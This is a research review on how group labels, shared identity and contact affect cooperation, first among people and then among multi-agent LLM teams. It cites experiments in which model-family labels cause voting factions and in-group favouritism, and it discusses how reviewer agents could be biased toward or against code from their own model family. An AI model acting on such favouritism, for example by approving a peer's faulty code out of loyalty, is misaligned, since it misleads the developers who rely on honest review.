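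In other experiments, people could help the whole group by taking less from a shared resource or giving more to it. Roderick Kramer and Marilynn Brewer ran three in 1984, with 172 students in all. Each student took points from a common pool and tried to make it last, believing that five others, some of whom did not exist, were drawing on it too. The experimenters drew attention either to an identity that everyone shared, such as living in the same town, or to one that divided them. When the pool ran low, students reminded of the shared identity took less than those reminded of the dividing one. In 2002, Arjaan Wit and Norbert Kerr told people that they were taking part as one group of six, as two groups of three or as six individuals. People gave most to a fund for all six when they were described as one group and least when they were described as two.

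*Changing Interracial Evaluations and Behavior* (Nier, Gaertner and colleagues, 2001) reports a field experiment at a football match between the University of Delaware and Westchester State University. Interviewers wearing a hat from one of the two universities asked fans in team clothing to answer questions about food. White fans agreed 59% of the time when a Black interviewer wore their own team's hat and 36% when the hat was the rival's. With White interviewers the figures were 44% and 37%, which was not a significant difference. The study shows an effect on real behaviour between strangers, though the favour requested was small. Since every interviewer wore one of the two hats, the result may reflect dislike of a rival as much as warmth towards a fellow supporter.

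### How strong the identity has to be

Economists usually study cooperation with a public goods game, in which helping the team costs the helper money. Suppose four players have ten points each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. A player who puts in one point gets half a point back, and each of the other players also receives half a point. Each player therefore earns most by contributing nothing, even though the team earns most if everyone contributes everything.

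In *Managing diversity by creating team identity*, Eckel and Grossman (2005) had people play a repeated game of this kind, presented as a problem of team production. They used several methods to give some of the newly created teams a stronger identity than others. They concluded that "just being identified with a team is, alone, insufficient to overcome self-interest" (quoted in Charness and Chen, 2020, *Social Identity, Group Behavior, and Teams*). Cooperation rose when team members had first solved a problem together.

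Other experiments had similar results. In 2007, Gary Charness and his colleagues divided people by the colour of a slip of paper and found that the colour alone did not change how they played. Cooperation was twice as high when players faced a member of their own group and also received a share of the group's earnings. *Identities, selection, and contributions in a public-goods game* (Charness, Cobo-Reyes and Jiménez, 2014) had teams solve anagrams easy enough that nearly all succeeded, and this greatly increased later contributions. But when players could choose their partners, the richer ones tended to choose one another over their anagram teammates.

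A model by the economists Roy Chen and Yan Chen, from 2011, shows why a weak identity might change little. It concerns tasks that are only as good as their worst part. Each of *n* players chooses an effort *x*, and player *i* earns

min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *c* · *x*ᵢ

where *c*, the cost of a unit of effort, lies between 0 and 1. Any effort level that all players share is stable. A player who does more pays for it without raising the minimum, and one who does less loses more from the lower minimum than the saved effort is worth. To predict which level a team will settle on, Chen and Chen use the game's "potential", a quantity that rises whenever a single player gains by changing effort. When all *n* players raise their effort by one unit, the potential changes by 1 − *nc*. If this is negative, the theory predicts the lowest effort.

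Now suppose that a shared identity makes each player give weight *w* to the others' average earnings and 1 − *w* to his or her own. The change in the potential becomes 1 − *nc*(1 − *w*), so the theory predicts the highest effort once

*w* > 1 − 1/(*nc*).

With *c* = 0.6, a team of three needs a *w* above 0.44 and a team of six needs one above 0.72, which means the six would have to care more about the others' average earnings than about their own. Below the threshold, a somewhat stronger identity does not change the prediction. Real players are less precise, but Chen and Chen's experiment supported the main prediction that a stronger identity raises effort.

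Strengthening a shared identity can make people too lenient with members of their own group. In an experiment by Yan Chen and Sherry Li in 2009, people were 19% more likely to reward a member of their own group for good behaviour, but 13% less likely to punish one for bad behaviour. A team that depends on reviewers to reject faulty code needs them to be willing to punish bad behaviour.

### Organisations made of several teams

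Many firms consist of teams that work with other teams. Joshi and Jackson's *Managing Workforce Diversity to Enhance Cooperation in Organizations* discusses the opportunities and difficulties this creates. Such firms are the closest human case to agents from several model families working on one project. Their employees can identify with the firm, their immediate team, or both.

An army has the same structure. Charness and Chen describe a 2006 study in which Lorenz Goette and his colleagues had soldiers in the Swiss Army play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The soldiers cooperated more with members of their own platoon, so formal membership in the same army had not made them treat the platoons alike. This is consistent with Gaertner and Dovidio's model, which requires people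 to have the wider group in mind, because soldiers see far more of their platoon than of the army as a whole. The agents from families A and B would be in a similar position if their team name appeared once in the instructions but their family names appeared in every message.

George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's 2005 economic model of the firm deals with a different shared identity, between a worker and an employer. Workers who feel like insiders think they should put in high effort, and falling short makes them worse off beyond any loss of pay, while outsiders think low effort is the proper standard. The firm can therefore tie an insider's pay less closely to results, and under some conditions it gains from spending money to turn outsiders into insiders. Two experiments fit this model. In India, Subhasish Dugar and Quazi Shahriar found that employer and worker reached the efficient outcome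 more often when they came from the same village. Jiang and Li (2019) created artificial groups and strengthened them with puzzles. Employers made more generous offers to workers from their own group, and those workers responded with more effort.

In both experiments, the shared identity included the person paying for the work. A name that covers only the workers may have different effects. For example, a developer who calls all six agents "Team Orion" gives them an identity that they don't share with the principal.

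### Unequal groups and valued identities

Critics of recategorization ask how members of a merged group picture the new group. In 1999, Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel proposed that people overestimate how typical their own subgroup is of the wider group, a tendency called ingroup projection. Majorities do this more than minorities. After a bank merger, for example, staff from the larger bank may assume that their way of checking loans is the new bank's way. Colleagues from the smaller bank then seem to be poor members of the new bank, even though they fully belong to it, and the common identity gives the majority a new reason to think less of them.

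Something similar could happen among agents even if they took no pride in the group. If five of the six agents came from family A, most of the code in the team's log would follow A's conventions. A reviewer that followed the same conventions as the log might reject sound code from a family B agent because it looked different from the rest of the team's work.

Another objection is that harmony can hide unfairness. Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Harmony*, assigned people to a high-power or low-power group and had the two groups discuss either what they had in common or how they differed. After discussing what they had in common, members of the low-power group expected fairer treatment from the high-power group, but that group's behaviour did not justify the expectation. If people expect fairness they will not get, they have less reason to press for it.

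*Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* supports this objection but makes it look less serious. The review was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and analysis before they saw the results. It combined 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. Those with more contact perceived slightly less injustice (a correlation of −0.07) and took part in slightly less collective action (−0.06). Between a quarter and just over a third of the studies found the opposite. Something other than contact may explain these correlations, and they concern contact in general rather than shared identity.

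People may also resist a common identity. Their existing group can give them self-respect and practical support, and those who identify with it most strongly may respond by insisting on how it differs from the others. Gaertner and Dovidio's solution is a dual identity, in which people keep their original group identity alongside the common one. In the United States, minorities tend to prefer a dual identity, while majorities tend to prefer a single common one.

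That difference in preference can make the remedy fail. In a 1999 experiment that Dovidio and colleagues describe, White students at Colgate University watched an interview with a Black student, who was working with the experimenters and said at the end how he saw himself. When he answered "primarily as a Colgate student", viewers later volunteered an average of 0.85 hours for a Black student organisation. When he called himself a Black Colgate student, a dual identity, they volunteered about 0.3 hours, roughly the same as when he mentioned only his race. In a second experiment, he needed help with a project of his own. Viewers offered to distribute an average of 2.73 posters if he had said he saw himself primarily as a Colgate student, and about half a poster if he had given either of the other answers.

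Ingroup projection could explain these results, as could a feeling among White students that a dual identity threatened their view of the college. The pattern differed among children in Portugal, where a single common identity reduced bias more for Black children and a dual identity reduced it more for White children. So no form of shared identity works best everywhere, and a form that suits one group may put off the other. An agent probably does not value membership of family A the way people value their groups. Chen's agents often gave out points in ways that did not match their stated loyalties, so a stated attachment need not hinder a merger.

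### How well the findings have held up

The classic experiments predate preregistration, and their samples were smaller than their headcounts suggest. The 1989 study treated each six-person session as one observation, because people who talk to one another influence one another. Its 360 students therefore provided 20 observations per condition.

*Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019. Attempts to change how people draw group boundaries, including recategorization, were the third most common type of intervention. Across all types, prejudice fell by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, but smaller studies found much larger reductions. The average was 0.61 in the smallest fifth of studies, where at most 25 people received the treatment, and 0.19 in the largest fifth, where 78 or more did. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how warmly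 people feel towards a group, those reductions correspond to gains of 13 and 4 points.

Publication bias is the likely reason. A small study reaches statistical significance only if its effect is large, and journals prefer significant results, so small studies with weak effects tend to go unpublished. Paluck and colleagues found signs of this in every type of intervention. When they extrapolated the trend across all the effect sizes to a hypothetical study large enough to have no sampling error, the predicted effect was close to zero. Only 7% of the outcomes they reviewed were measures of behaviour. Research on contact has a similar problem. Lowe's *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025) found an average effect of about 0.1 standard deviations in 41 preregistered experiments. Clochard's August 2026 analysis of 61 papers found about 0.3, along with signs of publication bias.

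The review by Paluck and colleagues is more relevant to prejudice between real groups than to arbitrary teams. Few of its experiments used artificial groups, and it excluded rivalries between universities. Agents with labels like Blue and Gold are more like the students studied in 1989 than people who hold a long-standing ethnic prejudice. The early results are therefore still worth considering, though this similarity doesn't make them more precise.

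A team that includes one of the model's creators recently ran a preregistered test. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), White American adults exchanged five rounds of messages with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot only delivered the treatment, and the study measured how participants thought of immigrants from Latin America. Depending on the condition, the chatbot argued that immigrants and other Americans were one group, that immigrants could be both American and Latin American, or that the groups were separate. In a control condition, it talked about technology. The analysis covered 658 people, short of the planned 800.

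The conversations changed how people categorized immigrants, though not quite as the model predicts. Compared with the control condition, people saw immigrants less as a separate group after conversations about a common identity (by 0.32 standard deviations) or a dual identity (by 0.29). Dual-identity conversations also increased agreement that immigrants belong to both groups, by 0.39 standard deviations. No conversation significantly increased agreement that immigrants and other Americans are simply one group, which is the change that recategorization aims for.

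Jeboda and colleagues found few direct effects on helping. They measured willingness to give, willingness to take political action, and whether people left an email address for up to three organisations that help immigrants. The overall test was not significant for any of these measures. People signed up for an average of 0.30 organisations in the common-identity condition and 0.27 in the control condition. In one significant comparison, common-identity conversations raised willingness to take political action from 3.45 to 3.85 on a seven-point scale. With nine such comparisons, a single result of that strength could easily be chance.

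The researchers also departed from their plan to exclude anyone who could not identify the chatbot's main topic. In the common-identity group, 65% failed this check, nearly half of them because they thought the topic had been dual identity. Two independent coders who did not know the conditions classified 98% of those conversations as being about a common identity, so the researchers kept the people who had made this mistake. The overall tests gave the same results under the original rule.

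Jeboda and colleagues suggest that arguments can change how people classify others without moving them to act, and that opinions about immigration were too polarised for a short conversation to shift. Both explanations are plausible, but neither would apply in the same way to arbitrary teams. They also found that people who saw immigrants less as a separate group were more willing to act, but this link was no longer significant under the stricter exclusion rule. The conversations most consistently changed the sense of separateness, without strengthening the sense of being one group. If agents respond in the same way, a developer may gain more by removing the labels that separate two model families than by giving them a shared name.

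## Removing or replacing group labels among AI agents

Researchers have tested hiding family names from agents more directly than giving agents a shared name. A developer can also change what agents read about one another by moving an agent to a new group or telling agents that they think alike. Of these approaches, hiding the labels has the clearest evidence of helping a team finish its work.

### When agents know one another's model family

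In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 9 to 25 agents play games that they win or lose as a team. The agents ran on open-weight models from up to five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM.

In Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader in each round, and the team wins once one candidate gets at least three-quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, every agent names a peer to remove, and a peer is removed if about two-thirds of the agents name it. The team wins when it has shrunk to the starting size of its smallest family. In both games, the team loses if it runs out of rounds, usually after 20. Each agent sends its vote and a short message to two peers of its choice, and reads only the messages sent to it.

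Each label was a word or two long. For example, an agent's instructions called it "a Qwen agent", and the list of peers gave each one's family in brackets. In some runs these labels were true. In others, the experimenters shuffled them so that every agent had a false one, replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, or left the labels out. They ran each version 50 times.

To find out whether a team had split, Del Giudice and colleagues drew an agreement graph, a network that links agents who influence one another's votes. Suppose agent 1 tells agent 4 that it is voting for agent 2. If agent 4 votes for agent 2 in the next round, the link between 1 and 4 becomes stronger. A standard algorithm, which didn't use the labels, then sorted the agents into communities whose members had stronger links to one another than to the rest of the team. The researchers compared these communities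 with the labels using adjusted mutual information, a score that is 1 if the two divisions coincide and about 0 if they match no better than chance. They called a team factional only if its agents also agreed more with peers who had the same label and both results passed statistical tests.

The scores below are the lowest and highest across teams of 9, 12 and 25 agents:

| Labels shown | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
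|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled families | The false labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled families | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

All 24 settings with family labels, true or false, produced factions, and none of the 12 without labels did. Agents given false labels mostly split along those labels. The highest scores for true families come from nine-agent teams with unequal family sizes, where some agents from the same true family inevitably got the same false label when the labels were shuffled. Colour labels also split every team. In one Exclusion setting, the score for colours reached 0.95, higher than any score for family names, so the reputation of a particular company's models can't be the main cause.

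The agents had little way of noticing a false label. When asked which family they belonged to, they answered correctly 35% of the time without a label, and repeated a false label 78% of the time when given one. In twelve-agent games without labels, no message named a model family, but with true labels, about 60% of the messages in Leader Election did. One agent described its election as "a race between the Qwen-led coalition and a unified GPT front".

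Writing style could reveal an agent's model family even without labels. Del Giudice and colleagues tested this by measuring how predictable each model found its peers' messages. Models found messages from their own real family slightly more predictable, but which votes they were inclined to copy depended on the announced labels. In short messages, style did not replace the missing label. The experiment doesn't cover agents that read hundreds of lines of one another's code, where there is more style to recognize.

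### What the factions cost

On average, true labels made the two games about 30% longer and increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model produces) by about 55%. The success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The averages for rounds and success leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which hardly any team won. In each cell below, the first figure is for teams without labels and the second for teams with true ones:

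| Task | Agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% / 96% | 6.9 / 9.8 | 91 / 161 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% / 86% | 7.2 / 10.5 | 114 / 208 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% / 84% | 7.9 / 10.9 | 216 / 403 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% / 89% | 12.0 / 13.9 | 166 / 227 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% / 50% | 17.3 / 18.8 | 219 / 295 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% / 0% | 29.9 / 30.0 | 623 / 711 |
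| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 82% / 75% | 8.4 / 11.0 | 316 / 346 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 72% / 64% | 12.6 / 14.5 | 395 / 430 |

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions with four answers each. The agents discussed a question while they elected a leader, and the leader's answer became the team's answer. Factions formed here too, with scores of 0.28 to 0.40 under true labels and at most 0.05 without labels. A team could fail by electing an agent with the wrong answer or by electing nobody in time. The success rate does not distinguish these failures, so labels may have slowed the election without making any agent reason worse.

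All the agents in a team had the same goal. Nobody gained if a relative became leader, and the instructions for Leader Election referred to all the agents together as "the group". In Gaertner and Dovidio's model, a common goal should help people see themselves as one group. Here it was not enough to keep labelled teams together. That is a bad sign for developers who hope a joint mission will make agents ignore their families. But the experimenters never varied the goal, so the factions might have been worse without it.

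One objection is that the two games gave agents almost nothing except the label to go on. Any leader would have served equally well, so an agent choosing among eleven strangers might use the label for lack of anything else. Voters also gave up nothing by voting, and Chen found that bare labels have the most influence when favours require no sacrifice. Exclusion may have encouraged factions too, since the number of survivors needed to win matched the size of the smallest family. The GPQA-Diamond results partly address the objection because the questions have correct answers, but the agents still held an election. The result is therefore strong for teams that have to reach agreement by discussion, but the harm could well be smaller in teams that settle most disputes with tests or compilers.

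### Hiding who gave an answer

Agents also respond to a more basic label, which marks an answer as their own or a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied this in debates where several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. They measured how often an agent that had disagreed with a peer then adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy).

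Their model of the debate separates what an agent believes from whom it listens to. Suppose an agent starts with a belief of strength *a* in its own answer and *p* in the peer's. Reading the two answers again adds a weight *w*ₛ to its own and *w*ₚ to the peer's. If *T* is the total of all these strengths, then

conformity − obstinacy = [(*p* − *a*) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)] / *T*

The first bracket is the difference in belief, and the second is the bias from knowing who wrote each answer. An agent with *a* = 3 and *p* = 2 slightly prefers its own answer. If it gives the peer's answer a weight of 4 and its own a weight of 1, it adopts the peer's answer with probability 6/10. If both weights were 1, the probability would be 3/7, and the agent would usually keep its own answer.

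Choi and colleagues made agents weigh their own answers and their peers' equally by deleting the labels that said whose answer was whose. In their main experiments, all the agents in a debate ran on the same model, so neither answer was better on average, and the gap between conformity (adopting the peer's answer) and obstinacy (keeping one's own) should have been close to zero. With the labels visible, the gap was often larger. Qwen-32B, an open model, adopted the peer's answer to medical questions 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time, a gap of 0.608. Without the labels, the gap was 0.024. Across 20 combinations of model and test, agents that saw the labels gave too much weight to the peer in 18 and to themselves in two.

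Deferring to a peer is useful when the peer is right, and anonymity preserved most of this benefit for Qwen-32B. On the same medical questions, anonymity reduced the rate at which the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one by 64.3%, but the rate at which it switched from a wrong answer to a correct one by only 14.9%. The method is less exact than the formula suggests, though. On Llama-8B, the gap went from 0.151 to −0.157, so agents that had favored their peers' answers now favored their own earlier answers about as strongly.

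This experiment hid authorship, not group membership, so it is not direct evidence about factions. It does show that deleting a few words of attribution can change which arguments agents accept.

### The price of anonymity

If models from family B tend to write code with a particular security flaw, reviewers that can't tell which agents belong to B can't check B's work more closely. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend keeping the model names in the orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks and passes messages between agents. The developer can still trace a fault to the model that caused it, while the agents see only the information they need about a peer, such as its strengths.

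Descriptions of abilities could also split a team, because arbitrary colours were enough to do so. If every agent from family B is described as "fast and cheap", that description works as a family label.

If the agents have already read a log that links names to families, as in Chen's experiment, hiding the labels is not enough. Giving every agent a new name would break the link, but it would also erase the personal reputations that the stronger models relied on.

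A new team can avoid this problem by giving each agent a fixed name that isn't linked to a family, as in Del Giudice and colleagues' games without labels, which used names such as agent_3. Agents can then learn that agent_3 writes careless code without learning anything about the other agents in its family. An older team would also need to clean its log by deleting the family labels and keeping the names.

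### Moving an agent to another group

A developer can keep the labels but change which agents have them. Chen tested this with twelve agents in three groups of four that differed in wealth, and everyone could see how much each agent had. After ten rounds of sharing points, every agent received an offer to change groups for free. Regardless of its answer, each agent then read several scripted continuations, one in which it had stayed and others in which it had moved, and divided points again after each.

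Agents that had moved to a new group favoured a stranger with the new group's label over one with the old group's label on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. On gpt-5.6-terra, the difference was 9.8 points out of 10.

After the labels changed, five models, including gpt-5.4 and gpt-6-astra, kept rewarding members of the old group who had been good to them. Others, such as gpt-5.6-terra and gpt-4.1, favoured the new group even over these old partners. A new label therefore takes effect immediately between strangers, but it overrides history with old partners only in some models.

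The move shifted the agents' favouritism to their new group without reducing it. A plausible reason is that they had seen members favour their own group and did the same in the new one.

Established members also didn't return newcomers' generosity. On 11 of the 15 models, they gave about 9 points to one another and about 1 to a newcomer, although no agent punished another for leaving. If a developer moved an agent from family B into group A, the agent would probably start approving A's code generously well before A's reviewers did the same for its code.

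Agents seldom changed groups when given the choice. Agents on eight of the 15 models turned down every free offer to move, and agents usually explained that their group had repaid their support. An invitation from the richest other group persuaded 93% of the agents on gpt-4o but at most 3% on six other models, including gpt-5.4 and o3. A developer can assign labels without the agents' consent, but a team that lets agents pick their own partners may keep its old divisions for a long time.

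Chen also found that other information can weaken a label's effect. On gpt-4.1-mini, favouritism was 6.7 points when the list of agents left out their wealth and 4.0 points when it was included. In code review, a note of how many of a peer's past changes had passed their tests might draw attention away from its family in the same way.

### A common name on top of the old ones

Recategorization would bring the groups together under one name, which moving agents between groups does not do. A direct test would keep the family labels, add a team name for everyone and measure whether the factions weakened. Neither Del Giudice and colleagues nor Chen included that condition. In Leader Election, the instructions treated all the agents as one group but did not name the group, and this wording never varied. Chen's agents changed groups, but the groups stayed separate.

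When groups changed in Chen's experiments, some models kept rewarding old partners despite a new label. This suggests that a common name such as "Team Orion" would help mainly among agents that have not worked together before. The effect of a message header such as "Orion, family A" is harder to predict, because the agent would share one label with the whole team and another with only some of its peers. None of these experiments shows which label it would act on.

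A researcher could run this experiment at little cost by adapting Del Giudice and colleagues' games to show or hide the family labels and, separately, include or omit a team name. If teams with neither did as well as teams with only the team name, the name would add no benefit beyond that of removing the family labels.

### Telling agents that they think alike

Another way to stress what agents have in common is to tell them that they make decisions in similar ways. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, did this before agents played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 3 and the other earned nothing. The instructions gave the two agents' reasoning a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and stated that each agent was still trying to maximise its own points.

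Without any mention of similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change happened by a score of 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of the time at a score of 80%, and it then returned to defecting as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Each figure is based on only ten decisions, so small differences between the models mean little.

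An agent could cooperate here purely for its own benefit, reasoning that if the other agent is likely to reach the same decision, choosing to cooperate makes it more likely that both will. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence about what a similar agent will do, but unsound under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't affect the other agent, who has the same reasons to defect either way. GPT 5.4 mini produced the causal argument even at 100% similarity, concluding that two identical reasoners would both defect.

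Kundu and colleagues turn the evidential argument into a definition. Let *b* be an agent's estimate of the probability that, if it changed its strategy, the other agent would make the same change. Two agents who follow the same strategy are in a similarity equilibrium if neither expects to do better by switching, given *b*. At *b* = 0, each assumes that the other will keep its strategy, and the definition becomes the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At *b* = 1, each treats the other as an exact copy, so they must choose the strategy that is best when both follow it.

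The usual textbook payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma are 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose both agents cooperate and one considers defecting. With probability *b* the other defects as well and the agent gets 1. Otherwise it gets 5. Staying with cooperation is at least as good if

*b* · 1 + (1 − *b*) · 5 ≤ 3,

which means that *b* must be at least 0.5.

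This calculation covers a complete switch to defection, but the definition also allows an agent to defect only occasionally, which is more tempting with these payoffs. An agent that defects with a small probability *e* gains 2 points when it alone defects and loses 3 when only the other agent does, which happens with a probability of about *b* · *e*. The expected gain is roughly *e* · (2 − 3*b*), so cooperation is stable against every possible switch only if *b* is at least 2/3. With the payoffs that Kundu and colleagues used (3, 2, 1 and 0), both calculations give a minimum *b* of 0.5.

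Several models behaved as though they were making this calculation, and some wrote it out. When the experimenters raised the reward for cooperation, the threshold in the formula fell, to 20% in one version. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 then cooperated almost every time once scores reached somewhere between 10% and 30%.

### Shared identity and correlated choice

A shared identity and a belief in similar reasoning can produce the same cooperation for different reasons. In Chen and Chen's model of team effort, identity raises *w*, the weight a player gives to what others earn. A similarity score raises *b*, the chance that the other player will choose the same way, without changing the player's goal. The written reasoning in Kundu and colleagues' experiment fits a change in *b* better. Agents on every model appealed to their own payoff and rarely to a wish to raise the total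 for both players. As the score increased, more of them argued that two similar agents would reach the same decision.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel tested more directly whether agents cooperate with copies of themselves out of loyalty or because they expect the copies' choices to match their own. Across over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models, agents cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy whose choices did. The apparent loyalty came from the expected match between choices.

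The difference between *w* and *b* matters in code review. When a reviewer from family A judges a change by a writer from family B, the writer isn't facing the same choice at that moment. A reviewer with a high *w* would still care about treating the writer well, but one that only believes in a high *b* has nothing to gain from it. Telling the two agents that they are 90% similar might stop both from using up a shared computing budget, but it gives the reviewer much less reason to be fair, unless they also review each other's code and expect to apply the same standards.

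Not all the cooperation came from careful reasoning about correlated choices. Kundu and colleagues told some agents that the score came from coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how an agent decides. Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Three models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. For these agents, the score worked partly like the labels Blue and Gold, as a sign of connection that carried no information.

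Wording also affected cooperation. When the same information appeared as a percentage of difference, Claude Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%.

Cooperation was also weaker in larger groups. In a public goods game with three players, only Gemini cooperated often at scores of 60% or higher, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. The formula gives a threshold of 50% for both this game and the prisoner's dilemma, so the models cooperated less than their own logic implies.

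### Telling an agent that it faces itself

Telling an agent that its opponent is the same model is a cruder way to indicate similarity than giving a percentage. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game and told each that its opponent was either "another AI agent" or the same model as itself. In two of their three studies, the second description was false. Each player received 10 points per round, and the experimenters multiplied the common pot by 1.6, so a player lost a net 0.2 points for every point it contributed, while the other player gained 0.8. The experimenters told some agents to put collective welfare first and others to maximise their own points, and gave the rest only the rules.

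The first study tested four models. When both players had selfish instructions, an agent that believed it was facing itself contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more per round. When both had collective instructions, it contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less.

Correlated choice can explain the selfish players' behavior. If the other player matches an extra point with probability *b*, the contributor gains 0.8*b* − 0.2, which is positive once *b* exceeds 0.25. But neither correlated choice nor a sense of shared identity explains why agents with collective instructions gave less. Long and Teplica suspect that these agents were wary of defection, though the agents' written reasoning seldom mentioned the opponent's identity.

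Much of the effect depended on how often the agents were told about their opponent. The first study reminded them every round, and Claude Sonnet 4's responses sometimes mentioned the repetition. The second study reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasons. The differences in the same two comparisons then shrank to about 0.6 points or less, in both directions. In the third study, four real copies of one model played together. When told this, Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions gave up to 2.5 points more, Llama 4 with selfish instructions gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

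*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied games in which players succeed by making the same choice. It found that telling models about the other player, such as whether it was a copy or a person, changed their beliefs about that player but had little effect on how well they coordinated. A model's name alone therefore seems an unreliable way to encourage cooperation.

Measured similarity scores worked better in some cases. When Kundu and colleagues calculated them from models' answers to questions about morality or personality, pairs of agents earned an average of about 1.7 points. Full cooperation would have earned 2 points and full defection 1. When the scores came from a difficult knowledge test, the average was 1.02, because the models' answers differed so much that their similarity scores were low, and they treated the low scores as a reason to defect.

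In a mixed team, such scores could restore the divisions a developer had removed. Suppose that agents from the same family score 95% with one another and 60% with agents from the other family. In the textbook version of the prisoner's dilemma, where stable cooperation needs a *b* of at least 2/3, an agent that treated the score as *b* could cooperate reliably with its own family but not with the other. The team would still split along family lines, even though the agent had no loyalty to its family.

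## Contact and joint work between groups

A developer can change how much agents from the two families work together without changing the names or labels in the team. Among people, contact of this kind is one of the most studied remedies for prejudice. Recent trials have found smaller benefits than early research did, and people often improve their treatment of only the out-group members they have met. A further problem with agents is that they may keep no record of having met anyone.

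### Allport's conditions

Allport doubted that simply bringing groups together would help. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, quote his warning about casual encounters: "the more contact the more trouble". He expected prejudice to fall when contact met four conditions:

- The groups have equal status in the situation.
- They have common goals.
- They cooperate to reach them.
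- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

A joint project at the two merged banks would meet all four conditions if staff from both banks held the same rank, shared a deadline, needed one another's work to meet it, and had the new management's support.

Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, tested three explanations of why contact works. People may learn things that contradict their stereotypes, become less anxious about meeting the other group, or begin to see its point of view and feel empathy. Lower anxiety and greater empathy explained more of the effect than knowledge did. This complicates the use of contact with AI agents, because knowledge carries over to them most easily. A model can read facts about a peer, but it is unclear whether a language model has anything like anxiety about strangers.

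### Robbers Cave

The best-known study of shared goals took place in 1954, when the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys aged about eleven to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys lived in two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, neither of which knew about the other at first. A tournament with prizes only for the winners soon led them to burn each other's flags and raid each other's cabins. The staff then brought the groups together for meals and films, but the boys traded insults and threw food. Relations improved after the staff arranged problems that the groups had to solve together, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start.

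Gina Perry, who studied Sherif's archives for *The Lost Boys* (2018), showed how much the adults had done to produce this story. A year before Robbers Cave, at a camp in New York State, Sherif had let the boys make friends before he divided them. Staff secretly damaged the boys' belongings so that each group would blame the other, but the boys worked out that the adults were responsible, and Sherif ended the study early. At Robbers Cave, he kept the groups apart from the start.

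Robbers Cave also studied only one pair of groups and had no comparison camp, so it is more an illustration of how shared goals might work than a test. The failed study is arguably evidence for contact, because boys who had already become friends were hard to turn into enemies. Shared goals don't always unite agents. In Del Giudice and colleagues' games, labelled agents formed factions even though they all had the same goal.

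### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. People who had more contact with an out-group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about −0.21, so contact accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in prejudice. The correlation was almost as strong for prejudice against the whole out-group (−0.213) as for attitudes towards the people they had met (−0.231).

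Only 5% of these studies were experiments. In the others, people may have sought out contact because they were already tolerant. Pettigrew and Tropp replied that the correlation was stronger where people had no choice about the contact (−0.28), and stronger still in experiments (−0.34). Most of their checks for publication bias found little cause for concern, but in one, the overall relationship was no longer significant after adjusting for small studies with weak effects that seemed to be missing.

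Paluck, Green and Green found 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. Contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, close to what a correlation of −0.21 implies, and prejudice was lower with contact in 24 of 27 comparisons. But the effects were weaker in the larger studies. Only three studies had a preregistered analysis plan, and their average reduction was 0.016 standard deviations.

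Three studies are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but Lowe's later review of preregistered experiments covers many more. In the 25 that tested contact separately from other parts of a programme, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome, that is like going from 50% to 54%. Lowe's model predicts that about a quarter of future programmes will have a negative effect.

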